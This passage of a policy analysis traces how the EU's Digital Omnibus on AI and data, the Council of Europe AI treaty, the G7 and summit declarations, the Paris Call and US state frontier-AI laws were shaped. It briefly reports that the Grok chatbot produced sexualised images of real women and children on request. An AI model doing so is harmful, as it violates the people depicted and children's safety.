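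At the meeting the Commission defended its mechanism. In slides published as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), it argued that the Act's first timetable had not matched the time implementation took, so the new one should depend on the tools being ready. The slides also show that little was at stake, because the mechanism could only make the rules apply earlier than their final dates. For Annex III, a decision after 2 June 2027 would make no sense, since the six-month notice period would run past the final date of 2 December. Had the Commission declared the tools ready as soon as the bill became law in mid-2026, the Annex III rules could have applied from early 2027, but this was unlikely given how late the standards were.

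### Who asked for fixed dates

Cyprus moved quickly, circulating a note on 9 January. It hoped for a negotiating mandate by March or April, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council launches technical work on simplifying AI Act*. It finished its first compromise text before the end of January, and governments replied with 226 pages of comments.

Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* describes those comments country by country. Several governments objected that the Commission's power to trigger an early start would leave companies uncertain. Greece suggested December 2027 for all high-risk systems, and Czechia suggested August 2028. Austria wanted a fixed timetable and was open to starting fines later. Bulgaria, Germany, Denmark and Finland preferred the "original timetable", which probably means the Commission's proposed timetable, because Denmark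 wrote two weeks later that extending the deadlines should remain the bill's main aim. Agence Europe also reports unanimous support for letting the Commission bring some duties forward, which is hard to reconcile with the objections.

Cyprus put fixed dates into its second text, sent out on 18 February. Governments' replies are in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Denmark welcomed the "definitive deadlines" and asked for official guidance at least six months before the rules applied. Ireland considered fixed extensions essential for legal certainty.

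It is therefore hard to credit one government with the idea. The dates came from the Commission. Denmark offered governments a timetable without a trigger in its December paper, two months before the comments from Greece, Czechia and Austria. But Denmark had already received written questions from other governments, which may have suggested the option, and Germany had sent a position paper on 23 October 2025, before the Commission published the bill. The record shows only that Denmark put the option on the list as chair and endorsed it as an ordinary member in February. Other governments would probably have raised it anyway, since a fixed date is easier for companies to plan around.

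### Spain's ban on sexual deepfakes

The origin of a new ban is clearer. The ban would cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Commission's bill would not have added anything to the AI Act's list of forbidden practices (Article 5). In its February comments, Belgium discussed "the Spanish proposal" to add a new prohibited system, and Slovenia supported "Spain's efforts".

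Ireland supported a ban if governments drafted it carefully. Slovenia warned against duplicating existing EU laws, which include a 2024 directive on violence against women that requires countries to make sharing such images a crime. Finland opposed any new ban because it would complicate the talks and push adoption closer to August. Belgium backed Spain's aim as long as it didn't delay the bill, and was waiting for the opinion of the Council's lawyers.

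Spain was not in the chair, and an ordinary member can rarely add a new subject to a bill that others want to finish quickly. Spain therefore needed the cooperation of Cyprus, which included a ban in the mandate that ambassadors approved on 13 March.

Spain's proposal came before the Council's text, and other governments' comments show that they were discussing it. But the ban might have become law without Spain. Parliament wanted one too, and in January 2026 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, had caused an outcry in many countries by producing sexualised images of real women and children on request. Spain most likely ensured that the Council entered the negotiations with wording of its own. Cyprus later said the joint compromise reflected that wording well.

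### From mandate to law in fifteen weeks

Parliament confirmed its position on 25 March, and the first trilogue took place the next day. By 17 April the negotiators had provisionally agreed on most of the text. Cyprus then asked ambassadors how far they could move on five open points, in a note published as the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). One was the exact wording of the ban. The table shows the other four, with the outcomes reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

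| Subject | Council's mandate | Parliament's mandate | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in products under EU safety law | AI Act applies directly | Largely exempt all of these products from the high-risk rules | Exempts only machinery; the Commission may limit the AI Act where a sector has similar rules |
| AI systems built on the same company's general-purpose model | AI Office supervises alone | National authorities may step in if the AI Office does not | AI Office supervises, except in areas such as policing, borders, courts and finance |
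| Machine-readable marks on AI content from existing systems | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 November 2026 | By 2 December 2026 |
| National sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision | By 2 December 2027 | Earlier | By 2 August 2027 |

The compromise on machinery illustrates the power to make proposals. Parliament wanted to move all the product laws to a different part of the Act, which no government supported. Cyprus offered ambassadors four options. The mildest was its own package of clarifications, and the most generous to Parliament also moved some laws, "for example the Machinery Regulation". The final law is close to this last option. Any government could have insisted on the mildest one, but the list made machinery the obvious concession if Parliament held out. Cyprus wrote that some of its package came from other governments' suggestions, so it may have been collecting ideas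 as much as inventing them.

The negotiators reached a deal in the early hours of 7 May. On 2 June, Parliament's committees approved it by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, one day before Cyprus's term ended, and the law took effect in July. The whole procedure took a little over seven months, compared with more than three years for the original AI Act.

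Much of this speed came from the deadline. If the talks had failed, the high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August 2026 without the standards, which hardly any government wanted. In the setter model, a chair gains when the fallback is unpleasant for everyone else. This fallback also put pressure on Parliament, whose position included a delay too. The Finnish and Belgian comments on the ban show that other governments judged new ideas partly by how much time they would take. The same pressure helped Cyprus keep the bill narrow, and Cyprus told governments to discuss the GDPR amendments separately.

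In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only gave Brussels more time. That is a fair description of the new dates, which give Annex III systems 16 more months and Annex I systems 12. But the law also adds a ban and stops the Act from applying directly to machinery.

### What governments took back from the Commission

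The Commission lost its power to start the high-risk rules early, but that power had little practical value. It lost more on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias if this is strictly necessary. The Commission wanted to extend the permission to all AI systems and require only that the use be "necessary". Cyprus restored the stricter wording in its first text. Portugal wanted companies to consult the data protection authority every time, and Sweden was the only government to support the Commission's article without reservation.

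A company that concludes its system is not high-risk, even though the system has a use listed in Annex III, must register it in the EU's public database. The Commission also proposed to drop this duty, but most governments wanted to keep it in a simpler form. Only France explicitly asked to abolish it.

Governments were more divided over staff training. The Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to make sure their staff understand AI, and instead have governments and the Commission encourage training. Malta, Belgium, Spain and France thought companies should remain mainly responsible. Cyprus nevertheless kept the Commission's approach in its second text. Estonia objected even to requiring governments to encourage training.

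The Council's mandate let the Commission's AI Office supervise systems built on a company's own general-purpose model, but added five articles that limited this new power by specifying what the office could do. The Commission estimated that the office would need 53 more staff for this work, and that national authorities would need 117 in total to do the same work. The final law keeps the most politically sensitive uses under national control through exceptions for police, border, judicial and financial authorities.

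Governments also used the bill to extend a deadline of their own. The Act required each of them to set up a regulatory sandbox by 2 August 2026. The Council asked for 16 more months, and governments got 12.

### How Cyprus dropped the AI training clause

The data bill went through the same working group under the same chair but progressed very differently over the half-year. Its most disputed provision concerned the use of personal data to train AI. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground to use someone's data, such as consent or "legitimate interest". Legitimate interest lets a company use data without consent, provided that it has a legitimate purpose, it needs the data for that purpose, and the person's interests do not outweigh its own.

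The Commission proposed a new Article 88c of the GDPR, which would state that companies may rely on legitimate interest to use personal data for developing and operating AI. In return, people would have an unconditional right to object. Ordinarily, someone who objects has to give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds.

Cyprus left this clause in its first text on the GDPR, and the digital rights network EDRi criticised it in *The Digital Omnibus*. In its second text, in mid-April, Cyprus took the clause out. It gave its reasons in a note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026):

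- Data protection authorities had already confirmed that AI developers can rely on legitimate interest, so the article would add no legal certainty.
- The GDPR applies to all technologies alike, and an article on AI would break with this.
- Singling out one legal ground could suggest that it ranks above the others, when companies are supposed to choose the right one case by case.
- An unconditional right to object might be hard to put into practice, because of the way AI systems and models are built.

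Cyprus kept one change that helps AI developers. Companies could process sensitive data that ended up in their training material if they had not set out to use it and took precautions.

Governments were still divided, although Agence Europe's headline, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, suggested that the matter was settled. Cyprus wrote in its note that "several delegations" had asked for the deletion, which is not necessarily a majority.

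Germany and Czechia called for Article 88c to be restored in written comments after a meeting on 15 June (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital rules)*, 2026). Cyprus had added a German passage on AI to the recitals, but Germany replied that the passage only worked together with the article. It urged Cyprus to restore the article "subject to the deletion of the last clause". That clause was probably the unconditional right to object, which came at the end of the Commission's version. Czechia called the return of the article essential before the Council closed its position. Germany added that Chancellor Friedrich Merz might complain to other EU leaders that week about the Council's lack of ambition.

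Industry was also lobbying for more radical changes, and on 8 June ministers from 14 digitally advanced countries had called for a more ambitious simplification agenda. CENTR's *EU policy update June 2026* (2026) lists Denmark, Cyprus and Ireland among them. Cyprus therefore supported a more ambitious agenda as a member state while negotiating a cautious text as chair.

Cyprus planned to seek a mandate from the ambassadors on 26 June, but withdrew the item the day before for lack of support, as Tar (2026) reported in *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support*. Germany, Czechia, Italy, Poland, Sweden, Denmark, Portugal and Austria had asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by the Czech industry association AAVIT. These eight countries have about half of the EU's population, well above the 35% needed to block. Cyprus may also have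 been wary of losing another vote. Two days earlier it had failed to win a qualified majority for a bill on environmental permits, according to the Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2026).

AAVIT presents the postponement as a success for its campaign with more than 30 other associations. The associations and the eight governments wanted similar things, but Germany's objections extended beyond AI to the provisions on cookies, anonymised data and the reporting of cyberattacks.

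### Ireland and the leaked draft

Ireland took over the data bill on 1 July. That month, more than 50 academics published an open letter in the *Financial Times* asking Ireland to step aside from digital and tax files during its presidency. One of them, Benedetta Brevini, a professor at KU Leuven, fears state capture, in which companies gain so much influence over a government that it no longer acts in its citizens' interests.

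The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (7 October 2026) explains why Ireland is open to this charge. Two companies, probably Apple and Microsoft, paid almost 40% of the country's corporate tax in 2024, or about €11 billion. Sixteen of the world's 20 largest technology companies operate there, and the sector employs more than 100,000 people. Ireland also leads GDPR enforcement against many of these companies.

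On 21 September the privacy campaign group noyb published a leaked Irish compromise text. noyb's *AI* (2026) reports that the draft brought back the training clause under a new number, Article 88bis. noyb's founder, Max Schrems, called the plan a "digital expropriation" of Europeans, because companies could use decades-old posts and chats, including those of people who had never used an AI service.

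Governments adopted a Council position with a similar clause on 21 October. The table compares the three versions.

| Point | Commission, November 2025 | Irish draft, leaked in September 2026 | Council position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the clause covers | Developing and operating AI | Processing "in the context of AI", including training and use | Developing and operating AI |
| Legal ground | Legitimate interest | Legitimate interest | Legitimate interest |
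| Is consent needed? | No | No | No |
| Safeguards | Unconditional right to object, and duties to limit the data, protect what a model retains and inform people | Allows use with "virtually no restrictions", in noyb's view | The GDPR's ordinary right to object (Article 21) and general duty to take suitable measures (Article 24) |

The Brussels Times reports that the Irish draft let companies train AI without consent. The Commission would also have allowed this, although the newspaper describes the draft as going further. The Council's version does go further on the right to object, which is no longer unconditional. According to noyb's follow-up article of 23 October, *AI* (2026), the Council's references to Articles 21 and 24 add nothing, because both already apply to all processing.

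According to noyb, the clause would mean that a company using AI automatically has an interest that overrides people's rights. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes a more limited change. AI providers already often rely on legitimate interest as a legal basis, and the clause would settle the dispute over whether they may. The clause refers to Article 6 of the GDPR, which requires companies to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. If courts continue to apply that test in full, Cyprus was right in April that the clause adds little. Germany and the industry pressed hard for it, so they evidently expect it to add something.

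### How much of the clause was Ireland's doing

According to The Brussels Times, governments removed the clause in June and Ireland put it back, but Cyprus's note shows that they removed it in April. More importantly, Germany and Czechia had asked for the clause in writing before Ireland took the chair, and The Brussels Times reports that Germany and other large countries informally backed its return.

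Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, argues that the draft proves Ireland cannot be an honest broker. Ireland's business-friendly GDPR draft of 2013 gives his view some support. An Irish spokesperson said the presidency wanted to cut burdens on business "while fully upholding data privacy and fundamental rights", but declined to comment on whether Ireland was an honest broker. Barry Colfer, who directs research at a Dublin institute for international affairs, argues that Ireland takes the role seriously and that its views on digital rules reflect a normal division within the EU.

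The voting arithmetic supports Ireland here, and any chair would have faced it. Cyprus had tried and failed to get a text without the clause through. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the October position. These three governments represent about 21% of the EU's population, so Ireland could lose only another 14%. The other six governments that had asked for a delay in June represent about 30%. Ireland had to win over several of them, including Italy or Poland, and restoring the clause was an obvious way to do it.

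The documents also link the most distinctive change, dropping the unconditional right to object, to Germany, which had probably asked for it in June. Ireland was not among the 14 governments that sent written comments after the June meeting, but this is weak evidence that it was neutral, because a government about to take the chair can make its wishes known in other ways. Still, the case against Ireland rests mainly on its interests, not on a written request like the one linking Germany to the clause.

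Germany then voted against the position over the new cookie rules, even though it had won its main point on AI. It had wanted an assessment of how those rules would affect the economy, and it wanted websites barred from repeating a consent request for three months rather than four.

The Council also changed the Commission's plans for personal data and cookies. The Commission had wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that the GDPR would no longer cover some data from which companies had removed names. Governments kept the existing definition, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, and added rules on when such data can still identify someone. They also rejected a system in which people would set their cookie choices once, for example in their browser, and websites other than those of media companies would have to respect them. Germany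 and France had opposed the system, while privacy groups liked it. It was still in Cyprus's April text, and Denmark welcomed its deletion in June, so governments removed it while Cyprus held the chair.

### A mandate that another country will negotiate

Parliament does not expect to adopt its position on the data bill until February 2027, so trilogues have not begun. The Irish presidency ends on 31 December, and Lithuania will then negotiate for the Council. Ireland wrote the Council's opening position but will not represent the Council in the final bargaining. Studies of earlier laws found that holding the chair helps a government most at that stage.

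Parliament is likely to resist, so the training clause could still change or disappear. In early October its political groups were still far apart, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). In June the civil liberties and industry committees had published a joint draft report that largely kept the GDPR's existing protections for individuals' rights and automated decisions (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026).

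Cyprus may look like a quick and neutral chair and Ireland a slow and partisan one, but the bills explain more than the chairs do. Cyprus chaired both bills, finishing the AI bill but failing to get a mandate for the data bill. Ireland reached a Council position on the data bill in less than four months, starting from a text that governments representing half the EU's population did not support. The AI bill had a deadline that nearly everyone feared, and its main provision, a delay, was easy to agree on. If the data bill fails, the GDPR stays as it is, which suits many governments and most privacy groups. A chair who wants to change the law then has to win support through the wording, which leads to accusations of bias that a chair who mainly sets dates can avoid.

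### What room is left for national AI laws

While the EU was revising its rules, some countries were writing their own. Italy's Law 132, adopted in September 2025 and in force since 10 October, was the first broad national law on AI in an EU country since the AI Act. It requires doctors and judges to make the final decision themselves, employers to tell workers when they use AI, and professionals such as lawyers to tell clients. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI services. The law makes it a crime to harm someone by spreading deepfakes of them without consent, punishable by one to five years in prison.

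Italy had little freedom to regulate AI systems themselves. Under the first recital of the AI Act, countries may not restrict the development, sale or use of AI systems unless the Act allows it. The Commission sent Italy an opinion on its draft AI law in November 2024, and the final law states that it creates no new obligations for AI systems or general-purpose models beyond those in the Act. Italy was in effect regulating professions, employers and criminal conduct, which remain largely national matters.

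The AI Act leaves governments some room of their own:

- They may protect workers more strictly when employers use AI.
- They decide whether their police may use live facial recognition within the Act's exceptions, and can forbid it altogether.
- They choose their supervisory authorities and set fines within the Act's limits.
- Military, defence and national security uses are outside the Act.

A country that dislikes the new delay probably cannot apply the high-risk rules earlier on its own, because the Act is meant to prevent such national restrictions. It also could not easily impose general duties on a chatbot provider based in Ireland, given the Google Ireland judgment. Italy's age rule may not last, since the draft KIDS Act would set a common European age limit that also covers chatbots.

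There is also little evidence that Italy's law inspired the EU's ban on sexual deepfakes, although the law came several months earlier. It punishes people who spread harmful images, while the EU ban applies to the AI systems that make them, and the governments commenting in February 2026 credited Spain. Denmark tried a different approach. In June 2025, days before taking the chair, its government announced a bill to give people rights over digital imitations of their face and voice, and said it would promote the idea to other EU countries. The Digital Omnibus does not include such a right.

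## Who has started international rules for frontier AI

Outside the EU, governments can rarely bind one another by majority vote. A government that wants other countries or their companies to follow its ideas on AI can propose a treaty, host a summit and draft the declaration, or pass its own law and rely on the size of its market. Governments have tried all three since 2019. Most of these efforts concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, though the one treaty covers all kinds of AI.

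### A treaty that began in Helsinki

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. Its member states take turns chairing it for six months, much as in the EU. Finland held the chair in early 2019 and organised a conference on AI in Helsinki that February. In May the members' foreign ministers, also meeting in Helsinki, agreed that the organisation should explore a legal framework for AI. In September the members set up a committee, CAHAI, to study whether one was feasible. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference and activities of the CAHAI* credits the Finnish conference with providing "the necessary impetus".

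Finland therefore chose a good moment but supplied no text. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reports that the Council of Europe had been studying AI's effects on society since the mid-2010s and had concluded that some regulation would help. Without Finland, another chair would probably have started the same process a little later.

The committee elected its own chair, Gregor Strojin, an adviser to the president of Slovenia's Supreme Court. By April 2021 it had 129 representatives, including 26 from internet companies. In December 2021 it published the main elements of a possible treaty. A second committee then negotiated the text. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador, chaired it for about two years, compared with the six months of an EU presidency, until governments agreed on the text in March 2024.

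He still didn't control the timetable. According to Hoxtell's interviewees, European Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks in 2022 because the AI Act was unfinished and EU governments had not yet given the Commission a mandate. The governments gave it one in November 2022, and serious negotiations began the following spring. A drafting group open only to governments wrote the text. Companies and campaign groups could comment on drafts but had little time to do so. Governments defended the closed group as faster and said leaks had been complicating the talks.

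### How Washington and Brussels changed the treaty's reach

Negotiators disagreed most about whether the treaty should cover private companies. The Commission wanted to cover them by default and let each country exempt them. The United States would accept binding rules only for public authorities and for companies working on their behalf, because Congress had passed no general AI law and the president could regulate little beyond federal agencies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position.

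The United States, Canada and Japan were observers without a vote, but CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* points out that the treaty would have had much less reach without their signatures. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* attributes the EU's eventual concession to the risk that the United States would leave the talks.

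Many EU governments had also weakened the Commission's negotiating position. Germany, France, Spain, Ireland and several others thought getting many countries to join the treaty mattered more than making it demanding. They risked little by accepting a weaker treaty, since the AI Act would bind their companies whatever the treaty contained.

Under Article 3, the treaty applies automatically to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each country must address the risks, but it may choose between applying the treaty's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures". The Commission won a requirement that each country declare its choice. (Hoxtell calls this arrangement an opt-in and The Loop calls it an opt-out, but they mean the same clause.)

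The United States, rather than the EU, wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly so that China and other countries with poor human rights records could not join without accepting limits on their security services. EU governments had just excluded national security from the AI Act and gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. The United States gave way. Each side therefore obtained the exemption that mattered most to it, and the treaty applies fully only to civilian government.

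The treaty also borrows from the AI Act. Hoxtell lists obligations that increase with risk, a duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and regulatory sandboxes. In data protection, an EU law had followed a Council of Europe convention, but this time a draft EU law shaped the convention. Neither Finland nor Switzerland was responsible for that content. The treaty has no special rules for frontier models.

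### One ratification in two years

The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed that day. By October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so four more ratifications must follow its own, including three by Council of Europe members. Even Switzerland, the chair's own country, is some way from ratifying. It plans to consult on its implementing law only in spring 2027, according to its federal communications office, OFCOM. Hoxtell thinks the United States is very unlikely to ratify under President Trump.

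Judging by the declarations on private companies, the treaty would change little for AI developers. The EU will apply it to them through the AI Act, which already binds them. Norway promised to apply the treaty's principles to companies directly, and Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The United States, which has the most frontier developers, has made no declaration and has no obligation to act.

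### What Japan and Britain wrote as hosts

A summit host can produce a text much faster than a treaty, because no country has to ratify it. Japan chaired the G7, a group of seven large democracies, in 2023. The group's leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process that May, and on 30 October they published a code of conduct with 11 actions for companies that develop advanced AI. It asks the companies to test their models before and after release, report publicly on what the models can and cannot do, share information about incidents and secure their systems against theft.

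Much of the G7 code overlaps with voluntary promises that the White House had obtained from American companies in July 2023, so Japan's distinctive contribution was getting the other governments to endorse such a list. The code's first use in lawmaking was awkward, because France, Germany and Italy cited the G7's principles in November 2023 when they proposed codes of conduct in place of legal duties for model developers.

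The AI Act's legal duties for the most powerful models, such as adversarial testing and incident reporting, resemble the G7's Japanese-led Hiroshima code. But the European Parliament had voted for duties on model developers four months before the G7 published the code, so it came too late to be their source. The code could still influence the EU's codes of practice, because the Act tells the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it helps to draw them up.

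Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in which they recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration imposed no duties on companies, but before the summit the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies.

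In May 2024 Britain and South Korea held a second summit in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to posing them. No other summit text is more clearly reflected in binding law. California now requires large developers to publish such a framework, and the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice expects one.

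Britain and South Korea deserve only part of the credit. Anthropic published a framework of this kind in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December, both before the Seoul summit. According to the findings in California's law, major developers had already adopted the practice voluntarily. The two governments most likely spread the practice to other firms, which made it easier for legislators to treat it as normal.

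The summits then lost their focus on safety. France hosted the next one in February 2025, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement. India hosted another in February 2026. No permanent body runs the series, so each host chooses the theme and writes a new text, and nobody has to carry forward the previous text.

### France's Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video, and issued the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The text has three main commitments:

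- a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with results in a standard format and a public repository for them;
- responsibility for everyone involved in AI, under the oversight of national authorities;
- shared reporting of serious incidents and early warnings.

Developers also promise to have ways to shut down models, including during training and internal use, and governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers. But developers will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text sets no deadlines or shared risk limits. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak.

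Accounts differ on who signed the Paris declaration. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) counts six countries and ten companies. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion.

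For companies that sell in the EU, much of the Paris Call repeats existing law, because the AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. The promise to be able to stop a model during training or internal use goes further, as does the request that governments clarify who pays for large-scale damage across borders. In 2023 France opposed fixed legal duties for model developers and defended Mistral's interests. Three years later it persuaded Mistral to endorse "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards".

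The declaration is four weeks old, and no binding law has yet drawn on it. Of the EU's 27 governments, only France, Finland and the Netherlands appear on the Dutch list, and they could not start an EU law without the Commission. Libnanews's *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international standards for AI to the G20, a group of large economies that it will chair in 2027. That would produce another declaration rather than a binding law.

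### California's text spreads to New York and Illinois

American states have gone further than any summit by passing binding laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed.

| Law | When the governor signed | In force | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days |
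| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025, amended March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours, and a state regulator that can write detailed rules |
| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Annual audits by independent outsiders, from 2028 |

New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed its own law. The New York bill would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a ban that California's law doesn't include. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it only after legislators agreed to amend it.

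New York's bill came before California's, but California enacted its law first. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) described the governor's first proposal as a complete rewrite of the New York bill, largely in the language of California's law. Legislators restored some of what she had removed, but the version she signed on 27 March 2026 matches California's law in most respects.

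The laws in all three states cover "frontier" models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserve the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls their definitions "materially identical". The matching numbers would be hard to explain by coincidence, and the governors' explanations confirm that they were copied.

The 10^26 figure is older than SB 53. President Biden used it in an executive order of October 2023 that required developers to report on their largest models, and Spain proposed the same figure to EU governments a month later. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but three states now use the figure in their laws. The EU settled on 10^25. The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore have systemic-risk duties in the EU but none under the state laws.

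Companies had a strong interest in identical laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the common text as the basis of a de facto national standard, which it called "reverse federalism". A developer that must already comply with California's law is better off if New York adopts the same law than if it adopts a stricter one. So California may have supplied the text while the companies did much to spread it. Their influence had limits, since Illinois kept California's definitions but added audits that neither earlier law required.

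These laws also apply to developers based elsewhere if people in the state can use their models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets this as covering every major frontier developer in the world. But a state attorney general might not be able to enforce a fine against a Chinese company with no American assets.

### The federal response

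The federal government has tried to override the state laws but has not yet agreed on what should replace them. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A later executive order created a voluntary scheme for frontier models and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide how much training compute a model must use to be covered.

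On 4 June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Its main provision for the states is a three-year freeze on their AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the freeze would cover laws on AI development and that auditors would examine the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

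The Illinois bill came too late to explain the audits, although they look like an Illinois idea. Legislators there finished it on 29 May, and six days is too short a time to have shaped a draft of that length. The freeze is a clearer sign of state influence, because there would be no reason for it unless state laws had become a problem for Congress or the companies. Differing local laws give the central legislature a reason to act, as they do in the EU under Article 114, and the states that legislated first may lose their own laws as a result.

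When Illinois's governor, J.B. Pritzker, signed SB 315 on 6 July, he blamed Congress and the president for being "unwilling" to pass similar legislation, the Springfield Business Journal reported. Congress has still not overridden state laws, and New York has opened registration for developers under its law.

### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread without any treaty. She built on an older idea, the "California effect", after that state's strict car emission standards, which other states copied. In her account, a market's rules spread when five conditions hold:

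1. The market is too large for companies to abandon.
2. Its regulators have the expertise and powers to enforce the rules.
3. The rules are stricter than elsewhere, so complying with them satisfies other countries too.
4. The rules protect consumers, who do not move abroad to escape them, unlike capital.
5. Companies find it cheaper to make one version of a product for the whole world than to make several.

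If all five conditions hold, companies follow the strict rules everywhere, which Bradford calls the de facto effect. They may then ask their own governments to pass the same rules, so that local competitors bear the same costs. This is the de jure effect. OpenAI's support for the state laws is much the same behaviour, except that the strict rules came from California instead of Brussels.

The evidence from the GDPR is mixed on whether companies apply EU rules worldwide. In 2018 Microsoft extended the regulation's main rights to customers worldwide. The same year, Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America no longer had a contract with its Irish company. That contract would have put them under the GDPR.

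Whether frontier AI meets the fifth condition depends on the rule. A developer will not train a separate model for Europe, so duties about training, testing or security will usually affect the model that everybody uses. Publication duties spread even more easily, because people anywhere can read a summary of training data that a company publishes for Europe. But a company can switch off a feature for European users or keep a product out of the EU. In 2024, Meta's licence for its first Llama models that could interpret images excluded companies and individuals based in the EU.

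The American developers that signed the EU's code of practice are unlikely to run one safety process for Europe and another for everyone else. This is the best evidence for a Brussels effect on frontier AI. But several of these companies had published safety frameworks before the code existed, so it is hard to tell how much of their practice is due to the EU. Stronger evidence would be a practice that a company adopted only because of the EU and then applied everywhere.

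Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that large American companies would probably follow some EU rules worldwide, particularly those for high-risk systems. Nobody can check the prediction about high-risk systems yet, because the EU has postponed those rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

The evidence that other governments copy EU law is also mixed. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has stricter duties for "high-impact" systems, much like the EU's high-risk class, but its maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. The American states preferred Biden's threshold to the EU's. In the Council of Europe, the EU had a large bloc of votes and an almost finished law to offer as a model, but it could not get the treaty to cover companies by default.

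### What the EU has that the other settings lack

| Setting | Who writes the first text | Can a majority bind a country that objects? | Who chairs | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU law | European Commission | Yes, by qualified majority | Each member for six months in a fixed order | Commission, national authorities and courts |
| Council of Europe treaty | Committee of government experts | No, each country decides whether to ratify | The committee elects its chair | National authorities; a conference of member countries reviews progress |
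| G7 | Host government | No | Each member for a year in a fixed order | Nobody |
| AI summits | Host government | No | Whichever country offers to host | Nobody |
| US state laws | State legislators | No, one state cannot bind another | Not applicable | State officials and courts |

Majority voting makes the largest difference between EU and treaty negotiations. Austria voted against the GDPR but still has to apply it, whereas the United States changed the AI treaty without having a vote. In the setter model, a reluctant government rejects any text it likes less than the existing rules. An EU chair can ignore such a government if enough others agree. A treaty chair has to either limit the text to what that government will accept or conclude a stricter treaty without it.

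Only the Commission can propose EU laws, so EU governments bargain over one text. In international talks, a government that dislikes a text can put its effort into another forum. The Paris Call alone mentions the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, a G7 meeting in Evian, a UN Security Council meeting and a separate call for control of frontier models.

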